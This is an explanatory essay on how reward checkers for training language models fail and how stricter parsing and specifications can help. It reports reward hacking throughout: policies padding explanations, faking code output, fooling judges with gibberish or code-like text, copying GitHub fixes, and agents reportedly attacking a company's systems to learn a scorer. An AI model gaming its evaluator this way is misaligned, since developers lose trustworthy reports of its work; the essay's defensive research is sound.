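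There is no field for flattery, urgency or hidden instructions, so they don't get through. This guarantee holds even if the first step goes wrong, because the program checks that step's output. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the success rate of manipulation attempts fell from 60% to 3% across three domains. These figures include the effect of a second firewall that limits the personal data the assistant sees, but for travel planning, conversion alone cut the rate from 55% to 1%. The assistant's plans were also rated slightly better than before.

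Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge limits to their firewall. It lets a false price through if the price is a valid number. About three-quarters of the manipulation that still succeeded involved offers of real products the user didn't need. The method suits fields such as travel and insurance, where designers can list most of what people need to say, but it suits open-ended work poorly. The attackers were prompted language models, not policies trained against the firewall.

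The same idea could apply to rewards. For the warfarin question, the fields might record whether the answer warns about bleeding, which painkiller it suggests and whether it says to stop the warfarin. A short program could compute the score from these fields, and an auditor could check the program for every combination of values. The converter would be a labelling function, like the code that turns camera images into `wet`. A policy could learn phrases that make the converter fill in a field wrongly, and the program would accept a wrong value if it had the right type.

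Discarding content that has no listed field protects an assistant, because that content can't influence it. In a reward evaluator, however, it would let the policy's errors in that content go unpenalized. If the author hadn't included a field for alcohol, an answer that wrongly called heavy drinking safe with warfarin would lose no reward, whereas a judge reading the whole answer might have noticed the error.

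## Does an optimizer behave like an attacker?

Language-theoretic security restricts what a program accepts because an attacker may have written the input. Its advice carries over to reward evaluators only if a policy in training produces inputs that are dangerous in the same way. The two situations correspond part by part:

| Attack on a program | Training on a reward |
|---|---|
| The attacker crafts an input | The policy produces an output |
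| The recognizer should reject invalid inputs | The reward evaluator should refuse reward to wrong outputs |
| An exploit makes the program do something its designers ruled out | A false positive gives reward to a wrong output |
| The attacker builds on attempts that worked | Training makes rewarded outputs more likely |

The agent that overwhelmed its judge with code-like messages fits all four rows. Froger and colleagues saw this in tasks where success requires only one action that changes anything, so the reward depended heavily on how the judge read a single text.

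### How a policy differs from an attacker

An attacker has a goal and often knows something about the target's code. A policy needs neither, because training reinforces whatever earned reward, but the policy can learn only from outputs it happens to produce. Dullien's attack on the linked-list server took five steps and succeeded only at the last. A person can plan such a sequence, but a policy without a plan would have to produce all five steps by chance before training could reinforce any of them.

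A policy makes up for this by making many attempts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) had an evaluator score 256 outputs at each of 500 training steps, or 128,000 in a run. That is enough to find an exploit that appears once in a thousand outputs, but probably not one that appears once in ten million.

The developer is also better placed than most defenders, because the developer can read every output, stop the run and restart from an earlier copy of the policy.

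A capable agent is closer to a human attacker because it can reason about how it is scored. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged models at the time too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and warned that this could change. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were attacking another company's systems, apparently to learn how a scorer worked.

### Selection amplifies errors without an attacker

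In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can separate it from the goal:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses errors that raise the score | The top-scoring answer is partly a lucky one |
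| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | Longer answers are better up to a point, and then they ramble |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing the goal | A teacher raises the grades |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

Only the adversarial kind requires an agent with goals of its own. In a simple example of the regressional kind, an answer's score is its quality plus an error. The two are independent and have the same normal distribution, with mean 0. An answer that scores 4 then has, on average, a quality of 2 and an error of 2. Choosing only answers with higher scores raises both averages.

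In this example quality still improves, though by less than the score does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a score depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If they are common enough, raising the score further can stop improving quality or even reduce it. An evaluator that is nearly always right but occasionally far too generous may therefore be worse to optimize than one that is often slightly wrong.

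Tests of an evaluator's accuracy can miss mistakes that a policy would learn to exploit. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robots, notes that developers measure agreement with human labels before any policy has been optimized against the evaluator. It recommends scoring a trained policy's behaviour twice, once with the evaluator used in training and once with a panel of evaluators that were not.

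### Random and systematic errors

A policy can't learn to cause random errors. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), such errors mainly slow learning as long as J, a measure of how much of the learning signal survives them, is above 0. When J is below 0, training makes wrong answers more common.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python problems and reversed all the test results for a random share of the answer groups. Reversing 20% of groups leaves, on average, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the original learning signal. The final score was within about one percentage point of the score from training without errors, although the 95% interval was from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 better. They drew new errors each time a problem appeared and say that their experiment does not model persistent blind spots.

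Egashira and colleagues studied persistent errors. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task on which training with an exact checker raises success from about 20% to 90%. They then gave the checker deliberate flaws:

| Flaw | Effect on true success |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | Slower learning, similar final level |
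| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

The two keywords had different effects because they led the policies to answer in different ways. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up its output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, one of the "python" policies gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

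Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by the average advantage that an exact checker would give to outputs containing the trigger, which is negative if those outputs are worse than the others in their group. When they repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers, common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative average tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

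The checker's error rate did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to a worse policy. The one-sided flaw probably trained the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

False rejections were much less harmful, even when the checker rejected every right answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese. The other kept using English but added repeated words that fooled the language detector, much as an attacker would to get past a filter. Both then learned the arithmetic, though late. A checker that rejects every answer on some subject would still prevent a model from learning it.

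These were artificial flaws in a simple task. The experiment shows what such errors can do, but not how often real evaluators have them.

### Seven flawed evaluators and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a less artificial task for which the true reward can still be computed exactly. A list of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's tool call, depending on ten features such as the user's role and whether a message contains credentials. The features combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out every decision. The policy receives the rules, one case and the decision, and must explain the decision in two to four sentences.

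A good explanation cites the features that settled the decision. The program finds every minimal sufficient reason, a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the others are and that has no feature to spare. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such reason. Recall is the share of the best-matching reason that the explanation cites. Apart from small penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision,

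true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps on each of seven kinds of flawed evaluator. The exact evaluator also scored every output but did not affect training. The table also shows how often each evaluator ranked the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. When a cell has two scores, they come from separate runs.

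| Evaluator used in training | Wrong rankings | True score, from 0.731 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only: checks the stated decision | 45% | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency: checks that the cited features settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only: ignores precision | 19% | 0.692 |
| Noise: misreads each feature 5% of the time | 8% | 0.821 |
| Noise: 15% of the time | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
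| Noise: 30% of the time | 35% | 0.641 |
| Coarse: can't tell related features apart | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Out of date: lacks one access rule | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 9% | 0.865 |

The clearest case of reward hacking involved the sufficiency evaluator. Adding features to a set never makes it less sufficient, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 0.55, but the flawed evaluator gave it the maximum score. On 96 held-out cases, the first run's reported score reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

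The outcome-only evaluator failed differently. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually earned full reward. This left no explanation with an advantage over the others, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

Noise at 15% did about as much damage as the sufficiency evaluator. With ten features, the noisy evaluator misread at least one in about 80% of explanations, which may be why the noise was more harmful than the random errors in Plesner and colleagues' experiment. But the noise also lowered the reported score, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong. The training method also mattered. In an earlier setup with larger updates and no limit on their size, the same noise drove the true score down to 0.083.

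The language model did no measurable harm, but it only listed the features that an explanation cited, and a program computed the reward from that list. The result supports using a model to convert text to a closed vocabulary, as in the firewall described earlier, though it comes from a single run. It is little evidence about a judge that applies a whole rubric.

Arunkumar and colleagues call an evaluator optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average. When the same amount of misranking reached training, optimistic evaluators did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. When the researchers repeated the work with different software and two models, the ratio was 3.2 (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5). The results therefore support the direction of the difference better than its size.

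The amount of damage from the sufficiency evaluator did not replicate either. It lowered the true score in all ten new runs, clearly in seven of them, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Changes to the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and length of training did not explain the gap. One model was hardly affected until the researchers gave it a better start. It then learned to pad, so the hack may require some competence. The researchers trained no model with more than 4 billion parameters, and explaining access rules is a narrow task.

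### How accepted errors can take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens once a policy produces some wrong answers that its checker accepts. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the average reward goes up by half, but the share of right answers falls from 0.42 to 0.36.

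The analysis gives two reasons why q can grow. First, changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones may make accepted errors more likely still, though this effect can also work in the other direction. Second, there is a feedback loop in which more of the reward reinforces wrong answers as more of the accepted answers are wrong. In a simple simulation, reward and correctness both improved when q started at 0.1. Correctness improved and then declined when q started at 0.3, and declined throughout when q started at 0.5.

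Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone. If a checker accepts 1,000 programs, it gives the same rewards whether all of them are right or 300 are wrong, so training proceeds the same way and leaves the same logs. Finding the errors requires some other knowledge of what a right answer is. For instance, a developer who knew that good explanations cite few features could have spotted the padding.

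Researchers tested the theory on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were right. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct training, 95.2% were right.

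These figures show how completely an exploit can take over, but the researchers had made this one easy to find. They put it in the prompt, and 30% of the examples in the model's earlier training used it.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained the same model on 250 problems, using the original tests in one set of runs and only the added tests in the other. The study was preregistered, so the main analyses were fixed before the data existed.

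After 400 steps, the policies trained on the weaker tests had earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the others. On new problems they did 0.20 points worse, and the upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5.

The weak tests rewarded some bad code. Zhang's audit examined 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and classed about 48% as genuinely wrong. Most of the others failed for different reasons, such as additional tests that rejected correct code. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no increase, though for one model the data could easily have missed a moderate rise.

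This is partly because a correct program and a wrong one that passes the same tests earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favour the wrong one. The holes were also specific to individual problems. The word "Certainly" earned reward on every arithmetic problem, but a program that wrongly passes three tests for one function probably won't help with the next. Zhang used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer tasks may give different results.

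### When to treat the policy as an attacker

The attacker model fits when an evaluator's errors are systematic, make scores too high, and can be triggered by the policy sometimes at first and more often with learning. Padding met the last condition because it worked in every case. The errors in Zhang's study were systematic and made scores too high, and the policy triggered them from the start, but there was no general trick for it to learn.

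A developer can check for such errors before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote padded, incomplete or irrelevant explanations and checked how each evaluator ranked them, which needed no trained policy. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. The results were a good predictor of which problems would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80), but not of how much harm this would do.

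Sampling an untrained model is less informative if the policy will learn to reason about its evaluator. An agent that can work out how the evaluator works may find an exploit that never appears in 16,000 samples. It is safer to treat such an agent as an attacker from the start, even if the evaluator's known errors are rare.

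## Should reward checkers parse model outputs strictly?

A developer who treats the policy as an attacker will want a checker that accepts answers only in an exact form. But that checker will also give no reward to correct answers in any other form. Internet engineers have argued about a similar trade-off for decades.

### Postel's principle and its critics

Jon Postel, who edited early internet standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. According to *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (Allman, 2011), this helped on the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, where programs by different authors often failed to communicate, partly because specifications were ambiguous. Messages have the best chance of getting through if every sender follows the narrowest reading of a specification and every receiver allows the widest.

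The same tolerance lets faulty senders go unfixed. Allman's own mail program, Sendmail, filled in missing domain names, so developers of faulty mail software had little reason to fix it. Web browsers accepted pages without closing tags, and such pages became so common that every browser had to accept them. Allman still wanted moderation rather than strictness everywhere, and noted that many websites wrongly reject email addresses containing a plus sign.

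*A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) proposes new wording for the principle: "Be definite about what you accept." In practice, this means generating a recognizer from a written grammar, which is the LangSec approach. The paper also argues that programmers misread Postel, who asked receivers to overlook technical errors only where the meaning was still clear. Whether a message is clear depends on what else the sender could have meant, so the paper treats clarity as a property of the whole protocol. For example, "1,234" is a clear answer if commas only separate thousands, but if answers can also be lists, it might mean 1 and 234.

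In 2023 the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, published guidance that also moved away from tolerating errors. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) describe a cycle in which receivers tolerate an error, senders come to rely on that tolerance, and every new receiver then has to tolerate the error too. They prefer receivers that fail visibly, so that the sender's developer learns of the fault. This works only if people can update the faulty software. Some members of the board did not approve the document.

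A policy in training meets that condition better than most internet software, because training updates it at every step. However, a reward of 0 is a poor error message, because wrong answers and badly formatted ones both receive it.

### Extract, normalise, compare

Most answer checkers work in three steps. Suppose a policy ends its solution with `\boxed{\dfrac{1}{2}}`, where `\boxed` is a command in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, that draws a frame around the final answer. The checker extracts the contents of the box, normalises them by removing differences in notation, and compares the result with the answer key. Leniency can enter at each step:

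| Step | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Error it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Read only the last box | Take the first number anywhere | "With 12 parcels, the robot needs 15 trips", when the key is 12 |
| Normalise | Change only spacing and notation | Drop whatever the parser can't handle | *a* instead of *a*² |
| Compare | Require exact equality | Allow a difference of 0.01% | 10,001 instead of 10,000 |

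The error in the second row can happen even if nobody chose to make the checker lenient. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one popular checker dropped the exponent when it parsed a boxed *a*². A checker that drops the exponent from the answer key will accept *a* as correct, and one that drops it only from the policy's answer will reject a correct *a*².

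He and his colleagues dropped that checker and another that sometimes stalled. Their final reward put the key in a box too before parsing it, because parsing it without one could change the expression. Even a single program can have a parser differential if it parses the answer and the key differently.

### Planted bugs and real tools

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote pairs of checkers, one with deliberate bugs and one strict, and ran both on the same generated outputs. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong Python programs, while the strict ones accepted none.

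Ray also added the strict rules one at a time and counted the errors that remained:

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted as Ray added rules |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic (120 wrong) | First number anywhere: 100. Require a marked final answer: 28. Reject contradictory answers: 28. Tighten the numerical tolerance: 0. |
| Tool calls (500 wrong) | Check required fields only: 437. Check the tool's name: 374. Check the values: 187. Reject extra fields: 124. Reject duplicate fields: 62. Allow nothing around the JSON: 0. |
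| Python (100 wrong) | Accept printed answers: 55. Compare returned values: 26. Add hidden tests: 0. |

This is a useful way to decide what to fix, but the order of the rules matters because a later rule can remove only the errors that earlier rules left. In arithmetic, most of the benefit came from requiring a marked final answer, which is easy for a policy to provide.

A search that could see only the rewards found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials. It drew from a fixed pool of answer templates, so this result depends heavily on how many of them were exploits. If three-quarters were, two random draws would include one about 94% of the time. Ray planted all the bugs, generated wrong outputs to trigger them and used toy tasks. The percentages therefore show that such bugs are easy to exploit, but not how common they are.

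Ray's test of existing tools had no planted bugs. Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face, accepted all 40 right answers in the set and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. In all ten, the value from the answer key appeared in a sentence but not as a marked final answer, so they count as wrong only if the marker is part of the task. A stricter checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted the same 40 right answers and none of the wrong ones, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 outputs, while Math-Verify could parse 90. This lower coverage didn't make it reject any right answers in this small set, though it might with more varied ones.

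A third tool, which checks JSON against a template, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls. But it failed to parse any of them, so its perfect score is no evidence that it can distinguish good calls from bad ones.

### Right answers that checkers reject

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) looked mainly at the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`. A checker that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong, so nobody has to judge each case. Four checkers gave 307,420 verdicts in total, including those from tests with deliberately wrong answers.

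| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Exact match, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle. The string rules ranked first partly because they weren't penalized for rejecting every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction.

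Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of Math-Verify's failures when parsing LaTeX. For example, it accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same text followed by a full stop. The 93% is partly a result of the test's design, because half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation. Math-Verify rejected about 37% of these, and about the same share of rewritten sets. But sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in Xin's source datasets, while any answer can end with a full stop. Rejecting the full stop doesn't prevent any exploit, since adding a full stop can't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

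The checker that tried exact, numeric and algebraic comparison in turn failed on equivalent answers only when it crashed or hit another parsing error. It was also the only one of the four to accept answers that were off by one, accepting 16% of them overall. Its tolerance was 0.01% of the right answer, so it rejected all off-by-one answers when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upward. This checker was too strict about notation and too lenient about numbers, so making it stricter or more lenient throughout would fix one problem and worsen the other.

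Xin trained no policies, so the effect of this tolerance on learning is unknown. The near misses that held policies back in Egashira and colleagues' experiment are a poor guide to that effect, because its checkers allowed errors of at least 10%, a thousand times Xin's tolerance.

### Can a policy learn to avoid rejection?

Strict rules do little harm if the policy soon learns to follow them, as Egashira and colleagues' models did when a checker rejected a common formatting mark.

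Models trained on mathematics also learn to put answers in the format that checkers accept. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared four 7-billion-parameter models before and after such training. On multiple-choice tests in other subjects, publicly available answer-extraction programs measured an average gain of 22.5 percentage points. The gain shrank to 4.0 points when Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts a stated answer either in a box or in the text. The models had often given the right answer before training, but outside the box. Format accounted for 82% of the originally measured gain by Lyu's program, and for 77% when language models read the responses instead. A 32-billion-parameter model trained differently showed almost no such effect.

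Lyu's result suggests that policies can learn a strict format, but that scores from a strict checker can overstate how much else they have learned. A developer can avoid this by measuring progress with a more lenient checker than the one that computes the reward.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a more lasting problem. They tested three rule-based checkers on four sets of mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They also accepted a smaller share of right answers from stronger models, probably because only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers. A policy trained with a checker that accepted more right answers scored 2.3 points higher on average across six tests, and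 longer training did not close the gap.

These results are compatible because a policy can learn to avoid some rejections but not others. It can learn to put its answer in a box, because that helps on every question. But if a checker can't convert units, the policy can't learn whether to write "3 hours" or "180 minutes", because it isn't given the answer key and the preferred unit changes from question to question. Specifying minutes in the question solves this without making the checker more lenient.

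Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) give further evidence in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that the choice of problems matters. They used a rule-based checker to train the same model on two sets of 2,000 problems. Before this training, the model averaged 48.2 on four standard tests. Training on problems whose answers were easy to check raised the average to 58.3, while training on problems with more flexible answers lowered it slightly, to 47.4.

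A checker can sometimes recognise more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. On 750 responses to problems chosen because their answers are hard to verify, one version of Math-Verify recognised 38.6% of right answers and accepted 1.6% of wrong ones. Another version recognised 68.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

### Adding a model to the checker

The better checker in Huang and colleagues' experiment was a hybrid, in which a language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. It added about 26% to the training time. Such a hybrid accepts any answer that either part accepts, including the model's false positives.

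An unmodified model with 1.5 billion parameters worked well in this role. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned it for checking, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. But when they used this version to train a policy, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, and GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish. A different model, which gives its verdict without writing out reasoning first, showed no sign of being exploited in a similar run.

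In a separate test, the unmodified model was also fooled, accepting empty symbols such as "{" as correct about 24% of the time, although the policy never exploited this in training. A format check before the model would have rejected both lone brackets and gibberish, because neither is a well-formed answer.

HERO, Tao and colleagues' method, gives the model less power. It uses a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score instead of a verdict. The rules first sort the policy's answers to a question into accepted and rejected. Within each group, HERO rescales the reward model's scores to a number s between 0 and 1, then computes

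accepted answers: reward = 1 − β + 2βs

rejected answers: reward = −α + 2αs

If α and β are both 0.05, accepted answers get between 0.95 and 1.05 and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. The reward model can rank answers within either group but can't lift a rejected answer above an accepted one. Its scores also allow learning when the rules reject every answer to a question. Without them, those answers would all get the same reward and none would have an advantage.

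When trained on the easy-to-check problems, HERO scored 62.0 on the standard tests, compared with 58.3 for rules alone and 56.4 for the reward model alone. On two tests with hard-to-check answers, it scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 and 54.6. Part of the gain came from separately giving more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Without this weighting, HERO scored 60.8 on the standard tests.

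HERO can't rank a right answer above a wrong one if the rules reject the right answer and accept the wrong one. The narrow range may also offer less protection than it seems to. Group relative policy optimization divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so if the rules reject every answer to a question, differences of a few hundredths become full-sized advantages. The reward model alone then determines what the policy learns from that question, and the policy could learn to write wrong answers that the reward model scores highly.

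### One published grammar for answers

Thomson and Schinazi distinguish a protocol that explicitly allows several ways to express the same thing from one in which each receiver guesses what a faulty message meant. Their example of the first kind is BGP, which internet networks use to exchange routes. Its standard originally required a router to reset the whole connection after an invalid update. Many routers ignored this rule and treated only the affected route as withdrawn. The standards body later adopted that practice and defined a response to each kind of error.

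A reward checker can be flexible in the same defined way. Suppose every answer in a dataset is a single number. The prompt could state this grammar:

```
answer   = ["-"] digits
         | ["-"] digits "." digits
         | ["-"] digits "/" positive
digits   = one or more of 0-9
positive = one of 1-9, then any further digits
```

This is a regular language, so a finite-state machine can recognise it. The checker removes surrounding spaces and a final full stop, rejects anything else outside the grammar, and turns the answer and the key into fractions a/b and c/d, which are equal if ad = bc. The checker therefore treats 0.5, 1/2 and 2/4 as the same answer, and it distinguishes 10,001 from 10,000 because it needs no tolerance.

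The `positive` rule is needed to exclude denominators of 0. Otherwise, the answer 0/0 would satisfy ad = bc for every key, and a policy could earn full reward on every question by giving that answer.

Before training, the developer should run every key through the same checker and reword or remove questions whose keys don't fit. He et al. similarly kept only problems for which Math-Verify could extract the dataset's answer from the worked solution. During training, the developer should count parsing failures separately from wrong answers, as Xin recommends for evaluations, because a sudden rise in failures points to a problem with the format or the checker.

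Enforcing the grammar while the policy generates its output would remove most formatting errors. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so software can block any token that would break the grammar. The policy then doesn't have to learn the format through lost reward, and gains from learning the format can't be mistaken for progress in mathematics. None of these studies tested a policy trained this way, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

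The approach suits questions whose answers people can compare exactly. A dataset that also contains sets, formulas or intervals needs a larger grammar and a separate equivalence rule for each kind of answer. A general test of whether two formulas are equal may be impossible, but the developer can restrict the permitted formulas, for instance to polynomials, which a program can always check for equality by expanding them. The grammar should cover only the final answer, because the checker does not need to read the reasoning before it.

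## Are reward hacks coding bugs or specification errors?

A checker can parse every answer correctly and still reward the wrong thing. A weaker language prevents some coding mistakes and makes others easier to find, but it can't add a goal that the author left out. How much it helps therefore depends on how many reward hacks come from coding bugs and how many come from specification errors.

### The perfect-implementation test

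In most cases, a reward hack is a specification error if a perfect implementation of the written specification would still reward the behaviour, and a coding bug otherwise.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching it, so the arm flipped the block over. This is a specification error, because a perfect implementation of that reward would still have rewarded the flip. The checker in the previous section that read *a*² as *a* had a coding bug, because a perfect comparison would have distinguished them. Training on rubrics can fail in both ways, since a judge may misapply a criterion or correctly apply a rubric that gives too little weight to accuracy.

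In 2018, researchers at DeepMind drew a related distinction between three kinds of specification, which Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, including that nothing gets broken. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, such as a formula that penalises slowness and rewards staying away from other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does.

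*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls any gap between the ideal specification and the design specification a misspecification. This includes both a formula with no penalty for breaking the mug and a correct formula in a program that confuses centimetres with millimetres. The perfect-implementation test splits the design specification into the formula and the program because the two mistakes need different repairs.

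### Nine cases

The first four cases below come from a public list that Krakovna maintains. The agent with the code-like text is the one from *Gaia2*, and the copied fixes come from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an updated set of coding tasks. The two mathematics cases come from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), and the train case comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). "Stricter parsing" here means limiting what the evaluator accepts, and "less authority" means limiting what the policy can read or change.

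| Behaviour | Written specification | Would a perfect implementation reward it? | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat circles and hits the same green blocks instead of finishing the race | Reward each block hit | Yes | A better goal (a restricted language could have exposed the loop) |
| A program-repair tool makes a sorting program output an empty list | The output is in sorted order | Yes | Only a better goal |
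| The same tool deletes the file of expected outputs and makes the program output nothing | The output matches the expected output | No | Less authority |
| A robot hand hovers between the camera and an object, and seems to be holding it | Grasp the object | No | None of the four, though a second camera might |
| An agent sends code-like text with no answer in it, and the judge accepts it | Send the user the right contact | No | Stricter parsing |
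| A model copies fixes from GitHub | Make the hidden unit tests pass | Yes | Less authority |
| A proof passes because of a bug in Lean | Prove the Lean statement | No | Stricter parsing, probably |
| A system proves something easier than the mathematician Paul Erdős intended | Prove the Lean statement | Yes | Only a better goal |
| A model lists the eastbound trains instead of giving a rule for them | Give a general rule | No | Stricter parsing |

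A restricted reward language wouldn't have stopped any of these hacks by itself. It would have helped most with the boat. If the author had written the scoring as a reward machine, the graph search that finds the pick-up loop could also have found the boat's loop.

The table can't show how common each kind of hack is, because people collect the surprising ones. It is also biased against restricted languages, since if a total language stops a reward program from hanging, there is no hack to report.

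The copied fixes show that a specification error doesn't always need a better specification. A frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word on 351 tasks that it solved, and only 237 of those results held up once GitHub was blocked. A copied fix is still correct, so even a perfect implementation of the specification would reward it. The specification didn't say that the model should work out the fix itself. The benchmark's developers cut off the network during the agent's run instead of adding that requirement. They also replaced an instruction not to edit the tests with a program that undoes any such edits.

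In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the bug let `apply?`, a command that searches for a useful lemma, report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three supposed proofs from the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. A checker that accepted only exported proofs and rechecked them, as Lean's community did for the Riemann hypothesis, would probably have rejected these because there was no checked theorem to export.

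The Erdős case is harder to classify. Someone had translated his Problem 124 into Lean in a weaker form than he intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until Harmonic's Aristotle found a trivial proof. This was a specification error if the Lean text is the specification, but a coding bug if the Lean text is an implementation of Erdős's own problem.

### When the code is the only specification

The test needs a written text to compare the code with. If a reward exists only as code, the code is a perfect implementation of itself, and nothing in it can count as a bug. Suppose the author of the Python warehouse reward types `or` in place of `and`:

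```python
if carrying or "dock" in events:
    return 1
```

The robot now earns full reward one step after picking up the package, as long as it stays off wet floor. Any programmer would call this a bug, but they would have to guess what the author meant, and that guess may be wrong when the mistake is less obvious.

This is another reason to write a separate requirement first, as engineers of safety controllers do. The requirement needn't be complete. "No reward before the robot reaches the dock" is enough to expose the `or`, and a tool could check it against a reward machine automatically. The requirement will be less useful if the same person writes both it and the reward with the same misconception, because both will then omit the case of a dropped package.

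Coding tasks have both a written description and unit tests, and comparing the two can reveal many contradictions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. Wherever a unit test looked too narrow, an AI agent wrote a patch that followed the description but differed from the reference fix in the detail being tested, and ran the tests on it. The audit found 1,091 tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, and two families of models agreed on 963 of them. Without the descriptions, none of these rejections would have counted as errors, because the tests alone would have defined the task.

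When a task's description and tests contradict each other, either one could be wrong. The auditors nearly always left the tests alone and added the missing requirement to the description. This makes the task fair, but it also makes an accidental detail of one programmer's fix part of the goal. The repairs were also difficult, and only 184 of 588 attempts passed the checks that followed.

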